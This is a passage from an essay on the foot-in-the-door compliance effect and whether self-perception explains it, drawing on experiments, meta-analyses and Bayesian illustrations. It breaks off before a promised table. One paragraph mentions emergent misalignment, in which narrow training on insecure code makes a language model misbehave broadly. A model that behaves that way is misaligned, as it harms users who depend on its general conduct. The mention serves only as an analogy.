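# Self-perception and rival explanations of the foot-in-the-door effect

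## The foot-in-the-door effect and how large it is

The foot-in-the-door effect is the finding that people who first receive a small request agree to a larger one more often than people who receive only the larger one. The name comes from door-to-door selling, where a caller who gets a foot in the door has a better chance of getting inside. Psychologists have tested the effect since the 1960s and still disagree about why it happens. Part of the disagreement is over how much a small act changes the person who does it. It may change how she sees herself, or only how she sees the person making the request.

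### The 1966 experiment

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the effect to psychology with two experiments in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). In the first, a man who said he was from the "California Consumers' Group" telephoned Palo Alto housewives picked at random from the directory. He asked some of them to answer a few questions about the soaps they used at home and, if they agreed, went through the questions (the performance condition). He asked others the same thing, but when they agreed he said that he was only lining up respondents and would be in touch if needed (agree-only). He described the organisation and its survey to another group but asked nothing of them (familiarization).

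Three days later, all these women got another call, and a fourth group got its first. The caller made a large request, asking each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products. Each condition had 36 women.

| Condition | What happened in the first call | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Request to answer soap questions; those who agreed answered them | 52.8% (19 women) |
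| Agree-only | Same request; those who agreed were not questioned | 33.3% (12 women) |
| Familiarization | Description of the group, no request | 27.8% (10 women) |
| No first contact | None | 22.2% (8 women) |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about 31 percentage points. Because the groups were so small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 52 points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a first request has an effect, but it gives a poor estimate of the effect's size.

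The two middle rows help separate possible causes. A woman might let the men in simply because she has heard of the organisation before, and the familiarization condition tests for that. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, concludes from it that earlier contact alone is not enough and that the women had to grant something first. That is a reasonable reading, though the difference is small, at 19 women against 10. The condition also controls much less well for trust than for name recognition, because a woman who has answered some questions about soap without coming to any harm has better grounds for trusting the caller than one who has only listened to his introduction.

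In the agree-only group, four more women agreed to the large request than in the group with no first contact, and seven fewer than in the group that had answered the questions. Either difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreeing to the small request is enough or whether the person also has to carry it out.

About a third of the women who heard the soap request refused it, but Freedman and Fraser still included them in the results. (Dolinski writes that the "vast majority" agreed, which overstates the figure.) Including them is the right way to analyse the data, even though the effect is supposed to follow from saying yes. The women were assigned to the calls at random, but they chose whether to agree, and those who will answer a stranger's questions are presumably more obliging to begin with. Comparing only those women with the whole control group would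 therefore overstate the effect of the first call.

The published percentages include women who refused the soap questions, so they understate the result among those who agreed. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* reports that none of the women who refused the questions later accepted the visit, so every acceptance in the performance group came from a woman who had granted the small request. If exactly two thirds of that group granted it, then 19 of those 24 women, or 79%, went on to accept the visit. They should be compared with the women in the control group who would have answered the soap questions if asked, but nobody knows who those women were. If the control group also contained 12 women who would have refused the questions, and all 12 turned down the visit, then 8 of the other 24, or 33%, accepted it. That assumption could be wrong, because refusing once may make a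 person less willing to grant the next request. The 12 control women had not already refused anything, so some of them may have been open to the visit.

### Terms and rival explanations

Most later studies kept the outline of this design. Researchers make a small request, then a larger one, called the target request, and measure how many people agree to the larger one. A control group hears only the target request. The foot-in-the-door effect is the higher rate of agreement to the target request among people who were first asked the small one, compared with the control group. This definition includes people who refused the small request.

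Freedman and Fraser suspected that granting a favour changes a person's view of herself. She becomes, in her own eyes, "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Their guess now has a good deal of competition, and the main candidates are these:

- Self-perception: people infer their own attitudes and traits from their behaviour and its circumstances, as an observer would, so a woman who has helped a stranger concludes that she is helpful and goes on to act like it.
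- Consistency motives: people wish to act, or to be seen to act, in line with what they have already done or said, whether or not their view of themselves has moved.
- Commitment: the first yes binds a person to a particular decision, task or person, and backing out becomes harder.
- Norm activation: the first request makes a social rule, such as the duty to help, more prominent in the mind, and the rule is still prominent when the target request arrives.
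- Availability: after a first yes, favourable information about the request comes to mind more easily than unfavourable information.
- Trust: a harmless first exchange makes the requester or the cause seem safer and more deserving.

More than one of these processes may operate in the same telephone call, as Burger (1999) argued in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, a review of three decades of experiments. The processes he lists include reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed, which would make people less likely to agree to the second request. If he is right, the size of the effect in any one study depends on which processes that study triggered, and strong opposing effects could average out to a modest one.

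### How large the effect is

The average effect is modest. Three meta-analyses in the 1980s found average correlations of .09 to .17 between receiving a first request and agreeing to the target request. When the groups with and without a first request are the same size and about half of all participants agree to the target request, the correlation equals the difference in agreement rates, so .09 means 9 percentage points and .17 means 17. The correlation for Freedman and Fraser's performance and control groups is about .32, roughly twice the top of that range.

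The figure of .17 comes from the meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) and describes the foot-in-the-door technique under optimal conditions. The meta-analysis also covered the door-in-the-face technique, in which the requester makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then a smaller one. Its effect was about as weak, at .15. Door-in-the-face worked only when the smaller request followed quickly, whereas the foot-in-the-door effect was unrelated to the delay between requests. The foot-in-the-door effect did depend on whether the first request came with an incentive, and the topic had to be prosocial, such as a charity or public cause rather than a sale.

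These patterns are limited evidence about which explanation is right. An effect that lasts for days is hard to explain if the first request merely puts something in mind for a moment. The role of incentives seems to support self-perception, since payment gives people a visible outside reason for the act, which weakens the inference from the act to a trait. But self-perception should also make a more effortful first request more effective, because effort without reward is stronger evidence of what one is like. The meta-analysis did not find that relationship and concluded that self-perception theory was seriously flawed. All of these patterns come from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways, so the missing relationship between effort and effect is weaker evidence than the same result from a single experiment that varied only effort.

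In Palo Alto, 22.2% of women with no first contact agreed to let the men in. From that baseline, a correlation of .09 would raise agreement to about 30%, and one of .17 to about 38%. In Freedman and Fraser's performance group, 52.8% agreed.

Chance probably explains a good part of why the original result was so much larger than the average. A correlation of .17 corresponds here to a gap of 16 points, which is within the range that Freedman and Fraser's data allow, and a striking first result is more likely than a weak one to be published and to prompt further research. A later study could easily miss the effect. If the true rates are 38% and 22%, an experiment with 36 people per group would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten. Reaching it four times in five would take around 130 people per group, or nearly 500 if the correlation is only .09. Hiller, Kwasniok and Mertins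 (2022), in *Gift-giving vs. requesting a favor*, registered a field trial between those two sizes, with 175 people per arm, in which the small request was to pass a 10-euro voucher on to a social project and the target request was to volunteer for it. Some smaller studies should be expected to miss the effect even if it is real. In research on blood donation, for example, some experiments have found that a small first act leads to more help later and others have not, according to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*

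In the most direct check on the 1966 result, *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine, once in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request raised agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it made no significant difference in either country. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski add that nobody has matched the effect size of the original studies.

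The failed replications count somewhat against the effect, but people have also become less willing to grant the target request. Agreement fell between 2003 and 2013, and when very few people will let a group of strange men go through their cupboards, a small favour beforehand can do little to change that. Macmillan Learning doubts that any woman would now agree to such a visit after a telephone call, and suggests that studies testing the same idea with a different request may be more informative. This objection has some merit, although a similar excuse can be found for almost any failed replication. If the effect needs a target request that a fair number of people would grant anyway, that is a real limit on it. The modest correlations from the 1980s still stand as averages over many kinds of request, but the replications make it unsafe to expect an effect of that size from any particular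 one.

### How far a first act might reach

The average effect size doesn't show what else has changed in the people who said yes. Any effect of a first act on later conduct is called carryover, and the explanations differ in how far they predict it will extend. Two requests can differ in the task (answering questions or putting up a sign), the cause they serve and who is asking, and the time between them can also vary. Freedman and Fraser's first experiment changed little besides the task. The same organisation made both requests, both concerned household products, and they were only three days apart. Almost every explanation listed above can account for carryover between requests this similar, so this famous experiment gives little basis for choosing among them.

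Experiments that vary how the two requests differ are more useful. Freedman and Fraser varied the task and the cause in their second study. Seligman, Miller and colleagues (1976), in *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, tested whether the two requests had to concern the same issue. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied when the larger request came (at once or two days later) and who made it (the same person or a different one).

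Carryover is trait-level when it extends to unrelated tasks, causes and people, as if a general disposition had changed. For example, a woman who answered questions about soap would be more willing to give blood or help a stranger with a pram months later. Carryover is situational when it is limited to a similar task, the same cause, the same requester or a short period. In that case, she would be more willing to help the California Consumers' Group this week, but otherwise much the same as before. Many results could fall between the two. An effect that persists when the requester changes but not when the cause does, for example, is broader than loyalty to one caller but much narrower than a change of character.

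The same question of breadth has come up for language models. In a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow set of bad outputs, such as computer code with hidden security flaws, can make a model misbehave on tasks unrelated to code. An explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect can shed light on this only if it predicts trait-level carryover and first holds up in people.

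## Self-perception: what people may conclude about themselves from saying yes

Dolinski (2009) says in *People in a freezer* that psychologists invoke self-perception more often than any other explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect, but thinks they are wrong to do so. Self-perception could also produce trait-level carryover more easily than the other explanations could, because a woman who has come to think of herself as helpful still holds that opinion when she hears each later request. Whether it would do so depends on exactly what she concludes from saying yes, which the theory leaves vague.

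### Bem's theory

Daryl Bem, a social psychologist, set out the theory in *Self-Perception* (1967) and restated it in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972). He thought that people often work out their own attitudes from what they do, much as they would work out somebody else's, although most assume they know them by looking inward. If you ask a woman whether her husband likes brown bread, she may answer that he must, since he is always eating it. Bem suggested that the husband may have little more evidence than she does.

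Bem came to this view from behaviourism. Adults teach a child words such as "hungry" and "afraid", but they can't see the child's feelings, so they go by what she does and what is happening around her. Bem argued that the child learns to use some of the same signs to describe herself, and keeps doing so as an adult.

The 1972 version contains two claims. The first is that people come to know their attitudes, emotions and other inner states partly by inferring them from their own behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. The second is that, to the extent that their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they are "functionally in the same position as an outside observer". The second claim limits the first, because strong inner cues make such inferences less necessary. For example, someone with a bad toothache knows she is in pain without having to notice that she is holding her jaw.

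The circumstances matter because they alone may explain the behaviour, whatever the person's attitudes. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), students who had just finished a boring task were paid either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task more favourably. On Bem's reading, $20 is a good enough outside reason, or external justification, for saying something one doesn't believe, so neither an observer nor the speaker would learn much about the speaker's opinion from the statement. A dollar is a poor reason, so a speaker who got $1 concludes that he must have enjoyed the task somewhat. Festinger and Carlsmith had attributed their result to the discomfort of contradicting oneself, and Wegner and Finstuen (1977) describe self-perception theory as largely a product of the controversy that followed.

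### From one favour to the next

Freedman and Fraser guessed in 1966 that granting a favour changes a person's view of herself, which is much the same idea as the one in Bem's paper a year later. When psychologists later applied Bem's theory to the result, they could also explain when this change should happen, namely when the person has no strong prior view of herself on the matter and no outside reason for what she did.

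The full explanation has four premises:

1. The person notices the act, in the sense that she treats it as something to learn from.
2. No outside reason is enough to explain it.
3. She therefore infers a self-label, which is a description of herself such as "I support safe driving" or "I am helpful".
4. The self-label is active when the target request arrives, and it guides her answer.

All four have to hold for the same person. If each held for 80% of people, independently of the others, the small favour would change the answers of only 41%. So the modest average effect doesn't count much against the theory.

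Dolinski particularly emphasizes the last premise. People's belief in their own altruism can affect a decision only if that belief is active when they decide, which may be days after the favour. Only experiments can settle whether it is active then. The other premises can be judged partly by considering what ordinary requests are like.

### Noticing the favour

People get a lot of requests. Dolinski had twelve female students in Poland keep a four-day diary of everything anyone asked them to do. They recorded 9.3 requests a day on average and granted 76% of them. Another twelve students, six women and six men, texted the experimenter after every request for three days, sending "Y" if they had agreed and "N" if they had refused. They reported 11.8 requests a day and granted 62%. The requests in the diaries ranged from telling someone the time to filling out a long questionnaire.

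These samples are tiny, but the figures are believable, and they are a problem for the theory. According to a 1983 count that Dolinski cites, the two requests in foot-in-the-door experiments were an average of 4.4 days apart. At the students' rates, a person would receive 40 or 50 other requests in that time and refuse between 10 and 20 of them. If she draws a conclusion about herself from answering a stranger's questions about soap, it is hard to see why she wouldn't draw one from each of these. She would then be revising her opinion of herself several times a day, but Dolinski points out that most people's self-images are fairly stable. He writes that psychologists who rely on self-perception seem to assume that nothing happens to participants between the two requests.

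The argument is good, but it proves less than Dolinski claims. People in the control group also get everyday requests, which blurs the difference between the groups without necessarily removing it. The theory also doesn't require people to change their opinion of themselves completely. A slight shift would be enough if it made a few more people in a hundred say yes. And many everyday requests presumably come from friends, family and colleagues, whom people have plenty of other reasons to help. A stranger's request on behalf of a cause may stand out from these, but it is less clear why a few questions about soap would.

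### Outside reasons and inner cues

People may have an outside reason for granting a small request even when, as with the women in Palo Alto, nobody pays or threatens them. The caller was polite, refusing a polite person is awkward, and the questions took only a few minutes. If someone had asked one of these women why she answered, she could reasonably have said that he asked nicely and it was no trouble, which is a fairly good explanation that doesn't involve her character.

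So the theory requires people to overlook mild social pressure but take account of payment. They might, since money is more conspicuous than politeness. Payment does seem to matter. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) found that participants who got $1 for signing a petition on homelessness were less likely to see themselves as altruistic than those who signed without payment.

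Bem's condition about weak inner cues is a bigger problem. An adult has decades of evidence about how helpful she is. Suppose she can remember 100 requests and granted 70 of them. One more yes raises her record from 70% to 70.3%. She has much less evidence about her opinion of a road-safety campaign she first heard of this afternoon. Bem's theory therefore applies best to new and specific attitudes and worst to general traits such as helpfulness, which are the self-labels that trait-level carryover requires.

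There is also some direct evidence against the condition. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) compared people who differed in self-concept clarity, roughly how definite and settled a person's view of herself is. In their first study, they asked some undergraduates, but not others, to sign a letter to the president in favour of aid for the homeless. A few days later, a caller asked them all to take part in a food drive. Students with clear self-concepts showed the foot-in-the-door effect, but those with unclear ones did not. If people fall back on their behaviour when inner cues are weak, the effect should have appeared mainly among the students who were unsure of themselves.

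A defender of the theory could answer that people with a settled view of themselves are better at keeping a new self-label until the second request. Another possible answer is that these people had no particular view on homelessness, however clear they were about themselves in general. Both answers are plausible, but the first has a problem, because a settled self-view should also have made people less likely to infer the label.

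### How much a yes should tell a person

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief, so it can show how much a sensible observer would learn from a small favour. Suppose that people are either helpful or unhelpful, and that a woman starts out thinking she is equally likely to be either. Her prior, the probability that she gives to being helpful before she acts, is 0.5. After she has said yes, it should be:

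P(helpful | yes) = [0.5 × P(yes | helpful)] ÷ [0.5 × P(yes | helpful) + 0.5 × P(yes | unhelpful)]

P(yes | helpful) and P(yes | unhelpful) are the shares of helpful and unhelpful people, respectively, who would grant the request. The halves cancel, so only the ratio of the two shares matters. The shares in this table are made up for illustration.

| First request | Helpful people who agree | Unhelpful people who agree | Probability of being helpful after a yes | After a no |
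|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| More demanding | 60% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| More demanding, with payment | 90% | 85% | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Here, payment has the effect Bem described. It gives unhelpful people a reason to agree, so they agree almost as often as helpful people do, and a yes becomes only weak evidence that someone is helpful.

But a trivial request has the same effect. The foot-in-the-door technique relies on a first request so small that most people will grant it, and doing what nearly everyone does is hardly evidence of anything. With these numbers, it would take about 13 trivial favours in a row to move the woman from 0.5 to 0.67, if each counts as separate evidence. One refusal would then put her back at about 0.5.

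People would learn more about themselves from agreeing to a more demanding first request, but more of them would refuse it. If 60% of 100 helpful women and 30% of 100 unhelpful women agree, the 90 who agree should raise their estimate of the chance that they are helpful from 0.5 to 0.67, and the 110 who refuse should lower theirs to 0.36. The average across all 200 is still 0.5, and it would be the same at any other rates, as long as people know the true rates and reason correctly. The foot-in-the-door effect is measured on those who agree and those who refuse together, so on this model the first request shouldn't change the group's average opinion of itself. It could still raise agreement to the target request if a rise in self-opinion affected people's answers more than an equal fall did, but Bem's theory gives no reason to expect that.

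Self-perception can therefore explain the effect only if people don't reason like good statisticians. People often don't, so this isn't a strong objection in itself. The strength of the objection depends on whether they make the particular mistakes that the theory requires.

People might neglect how common the act is. Suppose everyone treats the trivial request as if it were the more demanding one. A woman who grants it then moves to 0.67 instead of 0.51, and because nearly everyone grants it, the group's average rises to about 0.64. That would explain why such small requests work. However, Gorassini and Olson (1995), in *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?*, found that people rated themselves as less helpful after a small favour if they learned that everyone else was doing it too. People can evidently take account of how common an act is when told. They may still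 not think of it unprompted, which is all this explanation requires, but that is a guess.

Alternatively, the favour may work by drawing attention to a trait, whether or not it is good evidence for one. Wegner and Finstuen partly support this idea. In their account, the focus of attention determines whether people attribute an act to inner or outer motives. A woman who has just helped a stranger may be thinking about her own helpfulness rather than how many others would have done the same. A trivial act could have this effect as easily as a substantial one.

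But this reply leaves out much of Bem's theory. If attention to helpfulness is enough, the woman need not have concluded anything from her behaviour, and a questionnaire about helpfulness might work as well as a favour. The explanation also becomes hard to distinguish from norm activation, and neither explanation easily accounts for an effect that lasts for days.

Researchers can test whether people treat their acts as evidence about themselves by varying how much they do. *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* reports a field experiment that varied the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it. The results were compatible with some kind of inference about oneself but went against a strict version of self-perception theory. This fits the 1984 meta-analysis, which found no link between effort and the size of the effect.

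Some researchers still defend the theory. Gamian-Wilk (2017), in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, argues that carrying out the first request can change a person's self-image and so make them more likely to grant the target request. She also suggests that there may be two foot-in-the-door strategies, which work for different reasons. If so, self-perception could explain the results of some experiments and be irrelevant to others.

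### How broad the self-label is

Suppose a woman signs a petition for safer roads and concludes something about herself from doing so. Bem's theory doesn't determine what she concludes. Here are four self-labels that would fit what she did, with the change each should bring about.

| Self-label | What she should now be more likely to do | Where the change should stop |
|---|---|---|
| "I sign petitions" | Sign another petition, whatever the cause | A road-safety sign in her garden |
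| "I care about road safety" | Support road safety in other ways, whoever asks | A petition about litter |
| "I am helpful" | Help anyone who needs it, such as a stranger with a pram | A salesman's offer |
| "I say yes" | Agree to whatever people ask, including the salesman's offer | Help that nobody has asked for |

The last two are easy to confuse because most experiments measure agreement to a request for help, and both labels predict more of it. A researcher could separate them by testing whether the woman helps someone who hasn't asked, or agrees to something that helps nobody. The finding from the 1980s that the technique worked only for prosocial topics is weak evidence against "I say yes".

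Freedman and Fraser combined several of these labels. In their account, a person comes to see himself as someone who agrees to strangers' requests, acts on his beliefs and cooperates with good causes. Somebody could easily fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, since a person who acts on his beliefs might turn down many strangers.

A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong offers a narrower version, in which people label themselves as willing to grant requests "in the relevant domain". In one of its examples, an experiment by Nicolas Guéguen (2002), students in a computer discussion group who had helped someone convert a file were more likely, a few minutes later, to answer the same person's 40-question survey about their eating habits. The textbook suggests the label "I help people in my discussion group". That fits the result, but so would the broader label "I am helpful"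 or a liking for the person who asked.

Measuring the self-label doesn't remove this ambiguity if the two requests are similar in topic. Burger and Caldwell had participants rate their own altruism, a broad trait, but the petition and the food drive that followed both concerned homelessness. A participant who had concluded only that she cared about homeless people would also have been more likely to join the food drive.

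Dolinski points out that after granting a request, a person might see herself either as more inclined to a very specific action or as having more of a trait such as altruism or submissiveness. If the change is in a trait, he argues, the similarity of the two requests shouldn't matter. Seligman and colleagues found that it made no difference to agreement whether the two requests concerned the same issue, and Dolinski notes that Freedman and Fraser's second experiment produced a strong effect even when the requests had very little in common. Both results favour a broad label, if the effect comes from a self-label at all. But the failure to find a difference in one experiment doesn't show that there is none, and a broad effect could have some other cause.

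A single act is weaker evidence for a broad label than for a narrow one, even though the broad label would change more of a person's conduct. Signing one petition, for example, is decent evidence that a woman signs petitions but much weaker evidence that she is a helpful person. Suppose each label starts with a probability of 0.5. If 80% of habitual signers would have signed this petition and only 20% of other people would, then by Bayes' rule the probability that she is a habitual signer should rise to 0.80. Even with fairly generous rates of 60% for helpful people and 30% for others, the probability that she is helpful rises only to 0.67.

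The breadth of the label also affects how much Dolinski's diaries weaken the theory. If the woman has concluded that she cares about road safety, then telling someone the time or refusing to lend a friend money has no bearing on that label, and it could last the week unchanged. But a label that narrow can't explain an effect on unrelated requests. The broader label "I am helpful" can, but then every request she grants or refuses in the meantime is further evidence for or against it. Relevant requests can come up in the meantime even when the label is narrow. Many foot-in-the-door experiments asked students to fill out questionnaires, and nine of the twelve diary-keepers in Dolinski's four-day study got a request to fill out a questionnaire or survey.

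Self-perception theory is too easy to defend because it doesn't specify how broad a conclusion people draw about themselves. If a small favour affects only similar requests, defenders can say that people inferred something narrow, and if the effect spreads, that they inferred something broad. To test the theory, a researcher has to name the expected label in advance and choose a target request that separates it from the alternatives. For "I am helpful", that means a request with a different task, cause and person asking.

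## Does the self-image change, and does that change produce the second yes?

The self-perception explanation requires that the first favour change people's self-image and that this change lead them to grant the target request. In an indirect test, psychologists vary something that should matter if the theory is right, such as payment for the first favour, and count how many people then grant the target request. Because they don't measure self-image, they observe neither step, and the results can support self-perception only where rival explanations predict something else. In a direct test, psychologists also measure how people see themselves.

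### Varying the first request

Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To Comply or Not Comply*, tested what happens after a refusal as well as after a yes. In a telephone survey, they asked 30 people to answer eight questions, which almost anyone would do, and 32 others to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. Later, both groups got a request to answer 30 questions for a different organisation. Of those first asked the eight questions, 51.7% agreed, compared with 21.9% of those first asked the 50 and 33.3% of a control group.

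This design avoids the selection problem in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment. Because nearly everyone in each group gave the same answer to the first request, the people who said yes were not just the more obliging ones. The 30-point gap between the two groups is probably real, although with so few people its true size could be anywhere from about 7 to 53 points. The differences from the control group's 33.3% are less certain. The fall to 21.9% could easily be due to chance, and so could the rise to 51.7% if the control group was about as small as the others.

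Self-perception fits these results, since a person who answers a survey would conclude that she is the sort who does, and a person who refuses would conclude the opposite. But a consistency motive predicts them equally well, because someone who turned down the last survey can stay consistent by turning down the next. The results also fit Bem's theory badly in one respect. Fifty questions from a stranger on the telephone is a strong outside reason to refuse, so people should have learned almost nothing about themselves from refusing.

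The refusals are also puzzling because following a large request with a smaller one, known as the door-in-the-face technique, usually raises agreement. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975), who asked students to chaperone a group of juvenile delinquents on a trip to the zoo. Only 17% agreed when that was the only request, but half agreed if they had just refused to spend two hours a week for two years as counsellors. The usual explanation is that the requester seems to have made a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. In Snyder and Cunningham's experiment, the second request came from a different organisation, which had conceded nothing. But according to self-perception theory, a student who refuses to counsel delinquents should see herself as less helpful, whoever asks next. Either the pull to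 return a concession outweighs that change in self-image, or the change is small.

Burger compared agreement rates across experiments that varied three other features of the first request. The second column of this table gives the version that should change the self-image more. Each row comes from a different set of experiments, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| What varied | Version that should have more effect | Version that should have less | Target request only | Would a consistency motive predict the same? |
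|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | 44.0% (high) | 35.8% (low) | 27.9% | Yes |
| Payment | 50.0% (unpaid) | 38.3% (paid) | 43.1% | Not clearly |
| Labelling by the requester | 57.6% (labelled) | 45.7% (not labelled) | 24.4% | Yes |

Involvement is how much the first request demands of a person. *Acts of Benevolence* (Fennis, Janssen and Vohs, 2009) describes several experiments that varied it. Tybout (1978) had some people sign a petition and had others also explain their reasons for signing. Pliner and colleagues (1974) asked some people to wear a daffodil pin for the Cancer Society and asked others to persuade their families to wear one too. People who have argued for a cause in front of their relatives have better evidence that they care about it, but they would also look more inconsistent if they then refused to give it money. A stronger effect after a more involving request would therefore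 fit both self-perception and a consistency motive.

The involvement result is also not very secure. Neither the 1984 meta-analysis nor the field experiment described earlier (Dillard, 1990) found that more demanding first requests worked better. Involvement may matter even if effort alone doesn't, since explaining one's reasons is different from doing more of something tedious. But at least one of the involvement experiments (Seligman, Bush and Kirsch, 1976) varied little except the number of questions people were asked about the energy crisis, which was 5, 20, 30 or 45.

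Payment is a better test, because a person who took money for the first favour has still said yes and could still want to be consistent. In Burger's comparison, people who did the first favour unpaid agreed to the target request more often than people who were paid, by 11.7 points, as Bem's theory predicts. However, only 6.9 of those points come from the unpaid group agreeing more often than the controls, who never received a first request. The other 4.8 come from the paid group agreeing less often than the controls, whereas self-perception predicts only that payment should remove the effect. This shortfall could be chance, or people who were paid the first time may have expected money the second time. That expectation would explain the whole 11.7-point difference without any change in how people saw themselves.

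Dolinski cites a related experiment by DeJong and Musilli (1982), in which the first request did less to raise later agreement if the person making it had a disability. An expectation of money can't explain that result. Most people think they ought to help someone with a disability, so they have an outside reason for the favour and needn't look for one in their own character. A consistency motive doesn't obviously predict the weaker effect.

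*Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* gives some further support to the self-perception explanation. The researchers offered people a badge and then asked them to spend time at an event promoting blood donation. Taking the badge raised agreement when the researchers had first induced a prosocial motive, but had no significant effect when they had induced a concern with making a good impression. Someone who takes a badge to look good has an outside reason for taking it, and so has less reason to infer that they care about the cause. And if the foot-in-the-door effect came from a wish to *appear* consistent, it should have been strongest among people thinking about appearances. However, an effect can be significant in one condition and not in another even when the two conditions barely differ.

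Labelling, in which the requester tells people what their act shows about them instead of leaving them to infer it, produced the largest differences in the table. In a field experiment reported in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, Kraut (1973) told some people who had just donated that they were charitable and some who had refused that they were uncharitable. Another canvasser later asked everyone, labelled or not, to give to a second charity. Labelled donors gave more than unlabelled donors, and labelled refusers gave less than unlabelled refusers.

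Kraut's results show that describing a person can change what she does next, but they don't show that she would have arrived at the description alone, as Bem's theory distinctively claims. Praise also gives a person a reputation to keep up, so a consistency motive predicts the same result. In a 1978 thesis, Sivacek argues that self-perception theory is internally inconsistent and favours a social reinforcement explanation, in which approval rewards helping and so makes people do more of it. By the same reasoning, calling someone uncharitable punishes her for talking to a canvasser, and she may be less patient with the next one.

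The effects of payment, the requester's disability and the badge are therefore the most useful indirect evidence for self-perception, because people did much the same thing in each case but differed in how much of it they could attribute to themselves. A simple desire to be consistent would also produce the effects of involvement, labelling and earlier refusals.

### Measuring how people see themselves

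If people change their view of themselves, researchers should be able to detect it by asking them. Dolinski writes that such attempts have usually failed, but in different ways.

In two experiments by Gorassini and Olson, people who agreed to a small favour and got social approval for it rated themselves as more helpful. Hearing that everyone else was doing the favour too had the opposite effect, as the previous section described. But these ratings didn't predict who later granted the large request or the size of the foot-in-the-door effect.

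One self-rating did predict compliance. Before the experiments, women described themselves as more helpful than men did, and women were also more likely to grant the large request. Perhaps decisions are influenced by a self-image built up over decades but not by a change made ten minutes earlier. That would count against the theory, which depends on the recent change. But sex can't be randomly assigned, and women may have agreed more often for other reasons, such as a stronger social expectation that they would.

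Dillard also measured people's attitudes, which were unrelated to the size of the initial request or to whether people had carried it out. He thought people might still have inferred something about themselves. If so, they could have inferred it from agreeing alone. But it would then be hard to explain why, in Palo Alto, agreeing to answer questions about soap seemed to have less effect than answering them, although that difference could be due to chance.

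A first favour may also change how people see helping situations. A woman who expects helping strangers to be awkward, and finds that it isn't, has a reason to help again whatever she thinks of her own character. Rittle (1981), in *Changes in Helping Behavior*, compared this explanation with self-perception by measuring both, and found that the first favour changed how people saw helping situations rather than how they saw themselves.

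The best direct evidence for self-perception comes from Burger and Caldwell. Each participant came to fill out questionnaires alongside someone who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. While the experimenter was out fetching materials he had supposedly forgotten, this person asked the participant to sign a petition on behalf of homeless people. Some participants got $1 for signing, and some were told afterwards how helpful they were. The experimenter then returned with the questionnaires, which included a scale on which participants rated their own altruism. Two days later, a different person phoned and asked the participant to work on a canned-food drive for the homeless.

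According to Macmillan, 32% of the control group volunteered for the food drive, compared with 51% of those who had signed the petition without payment or praise. Signers who were paid a dollar volunteered no more often than the controls, and those told they were helpful volunteered more often than the other signers. The altruism ratings were also lower after payment and higher after praise. Burger and Caldwell then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one variable affects another through a third, and found evidence that the changes in self-concept accounted for the changes in volunteering. Six years later, Dolinski knew of no other study that had connected a first favour to a changed self-image and then to agreement to a second request.

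Burger and Guadagno's studies give the self-perception explanation some support but also complicate it. In their first study, described earlier, the foot-in-the-door effect appeared only among students with a clear view of themselves. Students with an unclear view became less likely to help with the food drive after signing the letter about homelessness. The same thing happened in a second study with different requests and another charity. In a third study, the first favour changed people's ratings of their own helpfulness in the same pattern as it had changed compliance in the first two.

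Helpfulness ratings and compliance seem to rise and fall together, as the self-perception explanation requires. But in people with an unclear self-concept, both fell. It's strange that doing a favour would make people think they are less helpful, and Bem's theory doesn't predict it. The reversal may explain why so many experiments find such small effects. If a first request raised agreement by 20 points in half of a sample and lowered it by 10 in the other half, the average effect would be only 5 points.

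Comello, Myrick and Raphiou (2016), in *A health fundraising experiment using the "foot-in-the-door" technique*, measured a narrower self-label during a real fundraiser for a cancer-awareness organisation. The first request made people more likely to think of themselves as supporters of cancer awareness, but donations rose only among people who were more worried and had a low to moderate preference for consistency. Results confined to a subgroup are often due to chance, and this one needs replication. If it holds, it resembles Gorassini and Olson's finding, in that most people's self-image changed but their behaviour did not.

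### Why mediation doesn't settle the matter

Burger and Caldwell's analysis comes closer than the others to showing the whole process. It estimates how much the first request changes the self-rating (*a*) and how much a change in the self-rating alters the chance of volunteering among people who received the same first request (*b*). The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect, the part of the first request's influence that supposedly passes through the self-image.

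Because the researchers randomly chose who would get the first request, *a* is a fair estimate of a causal effect. The same isn't true of *b*, because nobody assigned people a high or low opinion of their own altruism, and whatever led them to that opinion may also have led them to volunteer. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* points out that in mediation studies generally, randomizing the treatment does not make the relationship between the mediator and the outcome causal.

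An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that signing the petition makes some people feel warmly toward the homeless, and that this feeling is the only thing that matters. 20% of the control group have it, and 50% of the signers. Among people who have it, 80% rate themselves as highly altruistic and 80% volunteer. Among everyone else, both figures are 20%. The rating has no influence on volunteering whatsoever. The results would look like this:

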